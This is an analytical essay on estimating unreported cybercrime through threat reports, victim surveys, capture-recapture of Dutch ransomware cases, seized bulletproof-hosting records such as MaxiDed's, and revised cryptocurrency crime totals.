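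Customers put little pressure on companies to find the attacks they miss. In interviews with 14 security professionals, Bouwman and colleagues found that buyers liked small, selective feeds because they worried much less about missed attacks than about false alarms, which waste analysts' time. A feed can therefore satisfy customers and still be a bad basis for estimating how much abuse exists.

Many security vendors publish only a small fraction of their reports, as marketing, and AI laboratories that report on the misuse of their models also have to choose which cases to describe. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that security companies prefer to report attacks with a new technique, a prominent victim and a well-known attacker. They expected attacks on civil society groups, such as activists and charities, to be reported less because these groups can rarely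 afford expensive protection.

A dataset of 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018 includes 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. The company reports covered three operations against civil society in Africa, all in Egypt, while the 71 independent reports covered 12 across five African countries.

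The 13% is hard to interpret alone, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Independent centres also have a selection bias, since they look for attacks on civil society. Deibert founded the best known of these centres, Citizen Lab. The study's case of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, offers a better comparison. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, and the company SecureWorks found 36% in another. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

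Civil society features more prominently in paid reports than in public ones. It was the third most covered sector, after government and finance, in the two subscriptions that Bouwman and colleagues examined. The paid and public samples differ, and the subscriber had chosen only some of the topics on offer, but this suggests that companies notice more attacks on civil society than they publicise. If so, the gap in public reports is partly due to what companies choose to publish.

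The preference for new techniques probably matters more for evidence about chokepoints. Only nine of the 57 reports on APT28 mentioned its phishing for passwords, a simple method the group used repeatedly. By the same logic, a criminal who rents an ordinary server with a bought identity gives a security vendor little to show off. People who learn about evasion from public reports could therefore overestimate the skill it usually takes.

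### What one documented case can prove

These records are much better at showing that something is possible. In 2018, Citizen Lab reported that the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, was infected with Pegasus, spyware that its maker sells only to government agencies. If Citizen Lab was right, that one case shows that a lone critic can be a target for such spyware. If the US Treasury's allegations about First VPN Service are true, they also show that a false name can work, even if we don't know how often.

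Case files are also useful for their detail. From a statistical estimate, a host might learn that some fake customers get through, but a good case file can show which documents they used, how they paid and what eventually exposed them. Police who seize a server may also obtain messages and customer records that no outside observer could see. With enough detail, a host can test whether the same method would get past its own checks.

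Several cases can rule out a single careless company as the explanation. If investigators find that ten unrelated hosts accepted customers with false documents, the weakness is at least fairly widespread, although the share of hosts that have it is still unknown.

Such a case proves only that the method worked at the time. The company may since have fixed the problem, perhaps because of the case itself. The case is also better evidence about getting in than about staying hidden, since somebody eventually noticed the abuse. And if the case file leaves out the hosts that refused, nobody can tell how many the criminal tried before succeeding.

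## How much unreported crime do victim surveys and linked records reveal?

Many fraud victims never contact the police, but most can describe what happened if asked. Researchers who run victim surveys therefore ask a random sample of people or companies about specific kinds of crime in the past year, then scale the answers up to the whole population.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 adults in a sample say they lost money to fraud, and 60 of the 500 say they told the police. In a country of 40 million adults, this would imply 2 million victims, of whom 240,000 went to the police. The police can count only the 240,000, but the survey estimates both numbers and therefore the reporting rate, which is 12%.

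Adding questions to a victim survey can greatly change how much crime it appears to find. England and Wales added fraud and computer misuse to their long-running crime survey in the mid-2010s. According to the BBC's *Nearly six million fraud and cyber crimes last year, ONS says*, the new questions produced an estimate of 5.8 million offences for the year to March 2016. The headline estimate, which excluded these offences, was 6.3 million.

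### Reporting rates for online crime

Official surveys in several countries suggest that the police hear about roughly one online crime in seven or eight, and fewer hacking cases.

| Place and period | Type of crime | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Fraud | About 12.5%, to the police or Action Fraud |
| England and Wales, 2019–20 | Computer misuse | 4%, to the authorities |
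| Netherlands, 2025 | All online crime | 15%, in a formal police report |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Hacking | 10%, in a formal police report |
| United States, published in 2021 | Fraud | 14%, to the police |

The first figure comes from *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a news summary of ONS data. Action Fraud was the national reporting centre. *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys* (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, 2025) cites the 4% for computer misuse, along with 45% for robbery and 37% for theft in the same survey.

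The 15% comes from a Dutch government letter on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Victims of traditional crime filed a report in 31% of cases. A copy of the letter on 1848 adds that 52% of online victims told some organisation, which could be a bank or a helpline. The hacking figure is from Security Management's *Meer mensen slachtoffer van online criminaliteit in 2024*. The most common reason for not going to the police, at 40%, was that the victim hadn't thought of it or didn't find the matter important enough. Another 32% thought it wouldn't help.

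US figures are older and more limited. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) cites the 14% figure for fraud. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Bureau of Justice Statistics to add cybercrime to the national victim survey, according to *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America* (Stern, 2025). Stern chaired the expert panel that drew up the cybercrime categories.

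A low reporting rate makes any total based on complaints very uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) multiplies the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024 by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP, and then divides by an assumed reporting rate. A rate of 10% gives about $630 billion worldwide, and a rate of 90% gives $70 billion. The 10% goes back to a former head of the centre, who said that 10% to 12% of US victims complained in 2016. Lukosiute and her co-authors call the basis for that figure unclear.

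Dividing police figures by survey figures doesn't give a reporting rate. For fraud in England and Wales, the result would be 29%, more than twice the 12.5% that victims reported, largely because industry bodies supply most of the recorded cases.

The reporting rate for companies is harder to estimate. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's annual survey of organisations, 40% of businesses with a breach reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the company, though not necessarily to the police, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Lukosiute and colleagues put the reporting rate for businesses at around 10% to 18%.

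### What people can't or won't tell a survey

People can only report crimes they know about. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that organisations can describe only the breaches they have detected, so the survey may systematically underestimate the real number. Kemp, Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) point out in *The Dark Figure and the Cyber Fraud Rise in Europe* that some individual victims don't notice the fraud because they don't check their bank accounts.

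Survey trends are ambiguous. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) reports in *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient* that 4% of Dutch businesses had an incident from an outside attack in 2024, down from 11% in 2016. Better security is a plausible explanation, and CBS finds that large firms take more precautions, but the figure would also fall if intrusions became harder to detect.

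Survey totals also depend on how a victim is defined. About 2% of Dutch people aged 15 or over said they had fallen for phishing, but CBS's *Veiligheidsmonitor 2025* counts as victims only the 0.9% who lost money. The total excludes a person who handed over a password but lost no money, even though a criminal may have used that password to open or hijack an account.

Victim surveys also miss the people who don't respond. Meurs and colleagues cite a response rate of around 32% for the Dutch survey of individuals, and about 50% for a survey of businesses in England and Wales. If 32% of a sample responds and 15% of those people are victims, the true share of victims in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 68% are victims. Survey statisticians narrow this range by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less, such as young men, but weighting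 can't correct for victims being more or less willing to respond than non-victims of the same age and sex.

Survey estimates of total losses are much less reliable than counts of victims. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so a handful of answers can account for most of the estimate. If 1,000 people represent 200 million adults, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total, whether the claim is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

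Such mistakes don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to offset someone else's exaggeration. The "sex" in the title refers to surveys in which men report more female partners, on average, than women report male partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be equal, so some answers must be wrong. Reported fraud losses can't be checked this way.

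Lukosiute and colleagues based their main estimate largely on victim surveys, because surveys avoid the reporting bias of complaint data. Their estimate was about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. I think this tenfold range fairly reflects the evidence.

### Estimating hidden cases from two lists

Researchers can also use linked records to estimate unreported crime without surveying anyone. One method, capture-recapture, estimates the missing cases from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists first used it to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50 fish, and ten have marks. Marked fish seem to make up a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

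With two lists of crimes, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. The ratio m/n₂ is the share of the second list that also appears on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, this ratio estimates the share of all cases that are on the first list, so dividing n₁ by it gives N.

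The formula works only if both lists cover the same kind of crime in the same place and period, every entry is genuine, and the entries are matched accurately. If one list has a company's trading name and the other its legal name, an analyst may miss the match, which makes m too small and N too large.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Suppose there were 200 attacks, of which the police know of 100 and a security company knows of 50. If the lists are independent, about 25 attacks will be on both, and the formula correctly gives 200. If the company urges its clients to call the police, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate would drop to 125. If its clients prefer to avoid involving the police, the overlap might be ten, and the estimate would rise to 500.

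Lists can be dependent even when nobody passes cases between them. Suppose each list has an 80% chance of including any one of 100 attacks on large firms, and a 10% chance of including any one of 900 attacks on small firms. Each list will hold about 170 attacks and the overlap will be about 73, which gives an estimate of about 396 attacks instead of 1,000. The overlap consists mostly of attacks on large firms, so both lists seem to have better coverage than they do. Separate calculations for large and small firms would give the right answers, 100 and 900, but an analyst can only separate cases by characteristics that are in the data.

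### Three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks

Meurs and colleagues applied the method to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. They collected three lists of attacks on companies in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. The first came from police reports, and the second from the country's leading incident response firm, which helps victims recover and sometimes negotiate. The third came from leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish the names or data of victims who refuse to pay.

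Matching cases by company name, size and date yielded 477 distinct attacks. Large firms have more than 250 employees, medium firms 51 to 250, and small firms 50 or fewer.

| Where the attack appeared | Large firms | Medium firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Responder only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak site only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and responder | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak site | 8 | 12 | 1 |
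| Responder and leak site | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total known | 57 | 88 | 332 |

The two-list formula gives too low an estimate of attacks on large firms. The police recorded 48 attacks and the responder recorded 11, with ten on both lists, so the formula gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53. The three lists together contain 57.

The likely reason is dependence between the police and responder records. The police knew of ten of the responder's 11 cases, but only ten of the 19 on leak sites. The responder may advise its clients to go to the police, or an insurer may require victims both to hire the responder and to report the crime. Whatever the cause, police coverage looks better among the responder's clients than it is overall.

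Pairing the police records with the leak sites gives an estimate of 91 attacks, and pairing the responder's records with the leak sites gives 70. The second estimate rests on an overlap of only three attacks, so if one of those matches were false, it would rise to 105. These two sources may also be dependent, but in the opposite direction. If the responder helps a client negotiate a payment, the gang has no reason to name that client on its leak site, and the overlap will be smaller than chance would produce.

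### What the third list adds

A third list makes it possible to estimate some of this dependence. Each attack is either on or off each list, which gives eight combinations, and the data show seven of them. The eighth is the attacks on no list. Statisticians fit a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the expected number of attacks in each combination as a sum of terms:

log m_abc = λ + λ_a + λ_b + λ_c + λ_ab + λ_ac + λ_bc

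The terms with one letter reflect how many cases each list holds. The terms with two letters let each pair of lists overlap more or less than chance would predict. The model has no term with all three letters, so it assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong among cases on the third list and cases off it. The data can't test that assumption, because a test would need the missing eighth number. With it, the number of attacks on no list is

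(all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B × A and C × B and C)

This formula gives absurd results when applied to the table. For large firms it gives zero hidden attacks, because no case appeared only on the responder's list. For medium firms it requires dividing by zero, and for small firms it gives about 33,000 hidden attacks. Some cells hold only one or two attacks, which is too few to estimate every link separately for each size of firm.

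Meurs and colleagues therefore analysed all three firm sizes together with a simpler model. It assumes that the link between police and responder is the same for firms of every size, and that there is no direct link between police and leak sites. They compared six models and chose the one with the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms.

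The paper reports 138 attacks on large firms, of which 81 (59%) were on no list, and 219 attacks on medium firms, of which 60% were on no list. It describes the estimate for small firms as unreliable because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,300 to 7,100 hidden attacks. The small-firm figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 2,373 attacks, while the results section gives 2,373 hidden attacks and a total of 2,705.

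### An apparent double count

The published totals seem to count the known attacks twice. The six models give figures for large firms of 72, 81, 82, 87, 100 and 169. Meurs and colleagues treat 81, from their chosen model, as the number of hidden attacks and add the 57 known ones to get 138. But judging by the counts in their table, all six figures already include the known attacks.

The model that gives 72 is the easiest to check. It assumes that, among firms of the same size, whether an attack was reported to the police is unrelated to whether it appears on either of the other lists. Those two lists can therefore be combined and compared with the police list. For large firms, the police list had 48 attacks, the combined list had 27, and 18 were on both. The estimated total is 48 × 27 / 18 = 72, which includes the 57 known attacks. The same calculation gives 111 for medium firms and 1,182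 for small ones, matching the published comparison.

Refitting the chosen model to the table gives about 24 hidden attacks on large firms, and 24 plus 57 is 81. The figures for medium and small firms match in the same way. These calculations are not in the paper, and the published tables may omit something relevant, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

| | Large firms | Medium firms | Small firms |
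|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 57 | 88 | 332 |
| Hidden attacks, as published | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| Total, as published | 138 | 219 | 2,705 |
| Hidden attacks, recalculated | 24 | 43 | 2,041 |
| Total, recalculated | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| Share on no list, as published | 59% | 60% | 88% |
| Share on no list, recalculated | 29% | 33% | 86% |

If the recalculation is right, the three lists together missed about three in ten attacks on large firms, not six in ten.

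The choice of model matters just as much. The published estimates of hidden attacks on large firms range from 72 to 169 across the six models. The recalculated estimates range from 15 to 112, so the share of all attacks on large firms that appear on no list could be between 21% and 66%. The model with the highest estimate differs from the chosen one only by allowing a link between being reported to the police and being listed on a leak site. Such a link is plausible because a victim who goes to the police may be less willing to pay, and a victim who doesn't pay is more likely to end up on a leak site.

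The data barely favor either model. The chosen model has a BIC of 1,638.2 and the other has 1,640.7, where lower is better, but the Akaike information criterion, another common score, ranks them the other way. Meurs and colleagues set the higher estimate aside partly because the model that produced it also gives an unrealistically large number for small firms. That is a reasonable ground for doubting the model, but it doesn't show that police reports and leak sites are unconnected.

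### How many victims told the police

According to the abstract, companies reported only 41.4% of attacks on large firms to the police. But that figure is the share of attacks on any of the three lists, 57 out of 138. Nine of the 57 were not in the police data, so the police share is 48 out of 138, or 35%, if the published total is right, and 48 out of 81, or 59%, if the recalculated total is right. For medium firms, the shares are 34% and 57%.

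Large and medium firms seem to report ransomware much more often than individuals report fraud. Meurs and colleagues suggest that the severity of the attacks and the demands of insurers explain this. They cite earlier work that found reporting rates of only 2.8% to 5.1% for DeadBolt, a less serious form of ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses. A single reporting rate would therefore be misleading for ransomware, and even more so for cybercrime as a whole.

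### Does the national survey agree?

Meurs and colleagues also compared their estimates with CBS's *Cybersecuritymonitor 2023* (2024), which draws on a survey of about 20,000 Dutch businesses, and concluded that the two agree. In the survey, 4.0% of large firms had a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, both within Meurs and colleagues' confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.7%.

However, the two sets of figures appear to cover different lengths of time. The interval for large firms runs from 55 to 123 attacks over four years. Dividing by roughly 2,600 large firms gives 2.1% to 4.7%, so the interval is a four-year risk, while the survey figures are annual. The next table shows all the figures on an annual basis. Its ranges and last row are new calculations, not figures from the paper.

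| Annual risk of a ransomware attack | Large firms | Medium firms |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2021 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Survey, 2022 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Three lists, published totals | 1.3% (1.1% to 1.7%) | 0.6% (0.5% to 0.7%) |
| Three lists, recalculated totals | 0.8% (0.5% to 1.2%) | 0.3% (0.2% to 0.5%) |

On this basis, the survey figures for large firms are three to five times the recalculated estimate and well above even the published totals.

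Part of the gap probably comes from what the survey counts. Meurs and colleagues note that respondents may include failed attacks, or attacks on a supplier that disrupted their own business. The survey is also hard to reconcile with the police data. It implies about 160 attacks on large firms in 2021 and 2022, and respondents said they had reported about 48% of attacks to the police. That would be nearly 80 police reports in two years, but Meurs and colleagues found 48 reports in four years. They had removed failed attacks from the police data, which may explain some of the difference. Some respondents may also have said they reported an attack when they hadn't.

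CBS announced in October 2024 that a technical error had affected data in the survey report, and it substantially revised many of the figures in March 2025. A week later it removed the table on ransomware and the text on the total number of attacks because it had concluded that it could improve those figures. Meurs and colleagues had retrieved the report in August 2024, before these corrections. In a newer edition, about 1% of all businesses had a ransomware attack, according to Security Management's *Cybersecuritymonitor 2025 minder cyberaanvallen weerbaarheidskloof blijft*.

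More complete lists would help. NCSC's *Ransomware Jaarbeeld 2025* reports that the Dutch police, prosecutors, the national cyber security centre and ten companies exchanged information on ransomware incidents every month in 2025. That should reduce the reliance on a single responder. For capture-recapture, though, somebody would still have to match the same victim across the lists, and the participants would have to keep their lists separate, because overlap can't be measured once the lists are merged.

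### Crimes with nobody to ask

Both methods count crimes that harmed somebody who noticed. Ransomware suits them unusually well, because the attacker has to tell the victim about the attack to collect the money. Buil-Gil and colleagues point out that victim surveys miss victimless crimes, such as drug offences and tax fraud. Renting a server under a false name can be similar, because the hosting company gets its rent and may never learn that the customer lied. If the name belongs to a real person, that person may not know that anyone used it.

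If the renter later uses the server for phishing, a survey could find a person who lost money, but she is unlikely to know what checks the renter passed to get the server. Her answer would add one fraud to the total without helping to estimate the pass rate. One server can also produce thousands of victims or none. Stern raises a similar difficulty with data breaches, since one that affects a million customers could count as one crime or as a million.

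Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. It doesn't require victims to answer a survey, but every case must have some chance of being listed. Blocklists and hosts' abuse records could in principle serve as lists of rented servers, but a quiet server that only stores files may have almost no chance of appearing on either. The estimate would therefore cover the more noticeable servers but not these quiet ones.

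Criminologists can instead survey people about their own crimes. These surveys have worked best with teenagers. Buil-Gil and colleagues consider their validity doubtful for adults, except for groups such as prisoners and people in drug treatment. Prisoners may be easier to survey, but a sample of prisoners leaves out offenders who were never caught. In a study cited in Kleinewiese's *The Darkfield of Cybercrime* (2022), a quarter of respondents lied about their own deviant behaviour despite strong promises of anonymity.

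## What do seized criminal records show that outside observers missed?

A hosting company has to record which servers it has rented out, to whom and until when, so that it can bill its customers. If police seize those records, researchers get a list of servers that doesn't depend on a victim complaining, a feed detecting abuse or an offender answering a survey honestly. They can then calculate what share of all the rented servers also appears in outside records.

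The fullest records come from MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica that began openly selling servers for abuse in 2011. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed its database, which covers January 2011 to the takedown.

MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen merchants listed servers from legitimate hosts in its shop, noting which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. A merchant rented a server from the host only after a customer had paid for it. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale, and customers never learned that the merchants existed. The servers were traced to 394 legitimate hosts.

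Criminals may keep false records, so Noroozian and colleagues checked the database against other evidence. Police had tapped MaxiDed's main server for over two years, and the intercepted data matched the seized database. Every package in archived copies of the shop's website was also in the database. For more than 50 packages, the internal price matched what the legitimate host charged.

The payment check was weaker. Police had obtained ten days of records for one of MaxiDed's wallets at WebMoney, an online payment service, and these matched only 17 of the 31 WebMoney transactions in the database for that period. The other 14 may have gone through other wallets, but the paper doesn't explain them. About 3% of server orders referred to packages that weren't in the database. Most of the errors and gaps date from 2011 and 2012, so the later server counts are probably reliable.

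### How much the abuse feeds caught

The researchers compared MaxiDed's servers with six abuse feeds, four of which had data for 2016. They linked 985 internet addresses to MaxiDed that year. Clean-MX, which lists malware and phishing, flagged 85 of them, or 9%, more than any other feed. PhishTank, which lists phishing, flagged two, and the other two feeds flagged 29 and 12. The paper doesn't report how much the feeds overlapped, but together they must have flagged between 85 and 128 addresses, so they missed at least 87%.

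The 9% figure may understate the detection rate, because the feeds track phishing, malware, spam and botnet control servers, and many of MaxiDed's customers did none of these things. About a third of customers never bought a package that allowed abuse. Of the abuse-permitting servers that customers rented, 45% allowed nothing riskier than file sharing, adult content, chained VPNs or private download servers. If only 300 of the 985 addresses were used for activity that Clean-MX tracks, its detection rate was 28%, assuming that all 85 listings were correct.

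The comparison may also err in the other direction, by making the phishing feeds look better than they were. MaxiDed ran as many as 1,620 servers at once in these years, but the 985 seem to be only the addresses where the researchers found a domain name. Servers without one are probably less likely to appear on a phishing feed.

The result also depends on what the researchers count. In 2017, a blocklist from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, flagged 40 of MaxiDed's 906 addresses (4%) but 696 of its 3,573 domains (19%). One server can host hundreds of spam domains, so a blocklist can include a fair share of the domains but few of the servers.

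Security researchers had also developed ways to identify bulletproof hosts as a whole, but MaxiDed would usually have evaded the newest method. That method looks for abuse in blocks of addresses that WHOIS, the public register of address holders, lists as assigned by a legitimate host to a reseller. Noroozian and colleagues checked ten MaxiDed servers at each of 22 reputable hosts and found such an assignment in only 24% of cases, and none of the entries named MaxiDed.

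An older method looks for hosts that keep changing the networks connecting them to the internet, since networks tend to drop customers who draw complaints. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, tried this on a bulletproof host that operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany until police raided it in 2019. They found no such changes in six years of routing data. Spamhaus had listed the bunker's network, so even a notorious host can pass this automated test.

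### Why similar shutdown rates hide different risks

After abuse complaints, legitimate hosts shut down 15% to 23% of MaxiDed's abuse-permitting servers before the lease ran out, depending on the type of abuse. They also shut down 16% of the servers that MaxiDed rented out without permitting abuse. Permission for abuse might therefore seem to have made almost no difference to how long a server lasted.

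One reason for the similarity is that some customers bought the cheaper packages and abused them. MaxiDed's administrators knew about this and disapproved, because those customers were supposed to buy the more expensive ones. The 16% is therefore not a baseline for honest customers.

Lease length is probably a bigger reason, since customers with riskier plans took shorter leases, which left less time for complaints.

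| Riskiest activity the package allowed | Median lease | Shut down early | Implied risk per day | Median monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 16% | 0.19% | $50 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | 92 days | 18% | 0.22% | $67 |
| Chained VPNs, private download servers | 90 days | 23% | 0.29% | $55 |
| Link spam, gambling, fake pharmacies | 61 days | 20% | 0.36% | $108 |
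| Scanning the internet for weak machines | 46 days | 15% | 0.36% | $164 |
| Sending traffic with a false return address | 31 days | 19% | 0.69% | $174 |

The daily risks are rough new calculations, not figures from the paper. They assume that every lease in a group had the median length and that the risk was the same each day. Under these assumptions, the riskiest servers were 3.7 times as likely to be shut down on a given day as those with no permission for abuse. If customers had leased the riskiest servers for 91 days, hosts would have shut down about 46% of those servers early.

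MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and got no refund, so they had good reason to choose short leases. When a host shut down one of the riskiest servers, the customer lost a median of six days' use. Noroozian and colleagues describe these servers as disposable, and the price of a replacement matters more to such customers than how long one server survives.

Across all types of abuse, hosts shut down about 20% of the abuse-permitting servers early, while Clean-MX flagged 9% of addresses in 2016. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first covers servers over seven years and the second covers addresses in a single year. Still, they suggest that hosts often acted on complaints that never reached a public feed, such as those from copyright holders.

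### Prices, refusals and lost payment methods

At MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, the median physical server cost $146 a month if abuse was allowed and $95 if it wasn't, a markup of 54%. The median virtual server, which shares a physical machine with others, cost $35 with abuse allowed and $25 without, a markup of 40%. Earlier writers had assumed that bulletproof hosts charge far more than ordinary ones. Packages in MaxiDed's riskiest group did cost 3.5 times as much as those that allowed no abuse, but that comparison seems to mix physical and virtual servers, so better machines may explain part of the difference. Prices are also only indirect evidence of how hard a control is to get past.

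Customers bought only 3,066 of MaxiDed's 14,931 abuse-permitting packages, or about 20%, and Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand, not supply, limited the market. That is probably right, but an unsold listing is weak evidence that a criminal could have rented the server. Merchants copied many offers from hosts' public websites and didn't try to rent the machine until a customer paid. For the 80% of packages that never sold, nobody tested whether the host would have accepted the merchant as a customer.

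The orders are better evidence. The database has 14,271 server orders that match a known package, and the paper gives lifespans for 14,256 servers, so merchants seem to have filled nearly every order. If the database includes orders that merchants couldn't fill, the pass rate per actor was close to 100% for these experienced merchants. The pass rate per attempt is unknown, because the paper doesn't report how many hosts turned a merchant away before one accepted.

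Payment companies caused MaxiDed more trouble. It offered 23 payment methods over the years and withdrew eight. PayPal became much harder to use during 2015, and MaxiDed gave it up in early 2018. The records don't always show why a method disappeared, so MaxiDed may have dropped some because few customers used them.

MaxiDed found substitutes for PayPal. Customers began paying in bitcoin in large numbers at the end of 2013, and the company added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. Of its $3.4 million in revenue, $1.5 million came through WebMoney and $1.3 million through bitcoin. Levchenko and colleagues had found that means of payment were hard to replace in the spam trade of 2010, but by 2018 a bulletproof host could take its customers' money without a bank. However, the merchants who supplied MaxiDed received their share only through WebMoney and one other payment service.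 If those two companies had refused its business, the damage might have been greater than the loss of PayPal.

Higher costs might also have hurt MaxiDed, which made only about $280,000 over seven years, before wages and office costs, and lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners' file-sharing service, DepFile, rented servers through MaxiDed without paying for them and made $4.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

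### A host with 1.3 million complaints

Seized records can also show how a host responded to abuse reports. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studies an unnamed hosting company with a data centre in the Netherlands. Dutch financial investigators raided the company in September 2020 and copied its records.

Over the previous nine years, the company had received 1,309,540 abuse reports and sent its customers 9,227 notifications about them. The researchers could link 34,240 of the reports (2.6%) to a notification. Excluding copyright complaints, which made up 77% of all reports, the share was 9.7%.

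| Subject of the report | Reports | Share linked to a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 46% |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19% |
| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | 9,480 | 11% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 9% |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 4% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

The company's response depended heavily on who was complaining. It notified customers about 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its reports of botnet control servers. Spamhaus could extend a listing from one address to the company's whole network, and when it did, other customers couldn't send email. Netcraft, which specialises in getting phishing pages removed, got a response to 72% of its phishing reports. Fail2Ban, a program that can send a complaint automatically after repeated failed logins,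 accounted for at least 57,562 reports, and the company rarely acted on them.

The 46% notification rate for reports of child sexual abuse material may be much too high. One of the company's mailboxes held 38,425 automatic replies telling CyberTip, a Canadian reporting service, to use an online form instead of email. The study counts only 9,247 reports in this category from all senders, so at least 29,000 of CyberTip's emails seem to be missing from the count. If each was a separate report that led to no notification, the true rate would be between 9% and 11%. Many may have been reminders about the same pages, which would make the error smaller. Bijmans and colleagues suspect that the company deleted some reports from its mailboxes, but they don't estimate how this affects the rate.

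A notification didn't mean that the abuse stopped. The researchers found the company had ended its business with four customers over denial-of-service attacks and with none over child sexual abuse material. It once told a reseller it was cutting him off for running scans and password-guessing attacks on all his servers, but kept him as a customer after some argument.

From the outside, the company looked fairly ordinary. Hosts announce to other networks which blocks of IP addresses they use, and earlier research treated short-lived announcements as a warning sign. About 43% of this company's announcements lasted less than half a year, compared with 47% to 81% at three reputable Dutch hosts.

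About a fifth of the hosting company's registered customers drew at least one abuse report. In those cases somebody had noticed a problem and told the company, so most of the failure came after detection. More reports would probably have changed little unless they came from someone who could harm the company's business.

### Only hosts that got caught

MaxiDed's database includes servers that nobody noticed, but the company itself did attract attention. It advertised on the open web that it permitted abuse, and DepFile was a major hub for child sexual abuse material, which police have strong reasons to pursue. MaxiDed was also unusually large, with 2,921 abuse-permitting packages on sale at the time of the takedown, compared with between three and 55 at five rivals in an earlier study.

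A small host that takes customers only by recommendation might have fewer servers on abuse feeds, charge much more, or choose its customers so carefully that hosts rarely have cause to shut their servers down. In any of these cases, police would be less likely to seize its database. MaxiDed's figures are therefore good evidence about its own servers, including those nobody noticed, but much weaker evidence about bulletproof hosting in general.

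Bijmans and colleagues raise the same problem about their own study, since most bad hosts never face a takedown. The company they studied is a partial exception because it stayed in business after the raid, but it was already well known by then, having appeared on lists of the worst hosts for about ten years.

Researchers can also use databases that criminals sometimes leak from their rivals, though these over-represent businesses with enemies rather than those that police chose to pursue. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, observe that seized and leaked records often give the most accurate estimates of criminal revenue, but generally for markets that no longer exist. To avoid this problem, they watched a live, invitation-only Russian market in stolen online identities for 161 days and recorded which listings disappeared. The market banned some of their accounts during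 the study.

### Cryptocurrency totals that grow later

Late discovery also tends to raise estimates of illicit cryptocurrency for past years. Transfers on the main blockchains are public and permanent, but they don't include the names of the people behind them. When evidence links an address to crime, analysts label it as criminal and add everything it has ever received to the totals for the relevant years.

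| Firm and year of the activity | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion |
| TRM Labs, 2023 | $34.8 billion | Over $58 billion, then $73.3 billion |

Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) gives the revision for 2023, and Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives the one for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* gives the earlier TRM figures, and TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives the latest one. TRM's three estimates may not all use the same method.

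Chainalysis's first estimate was 52% of its revised estimate for 2023 and 72% for 2024. If the definitions had stayed the same, the first count would have included at most these shares of the true total, because the revised totals are still incomplete.

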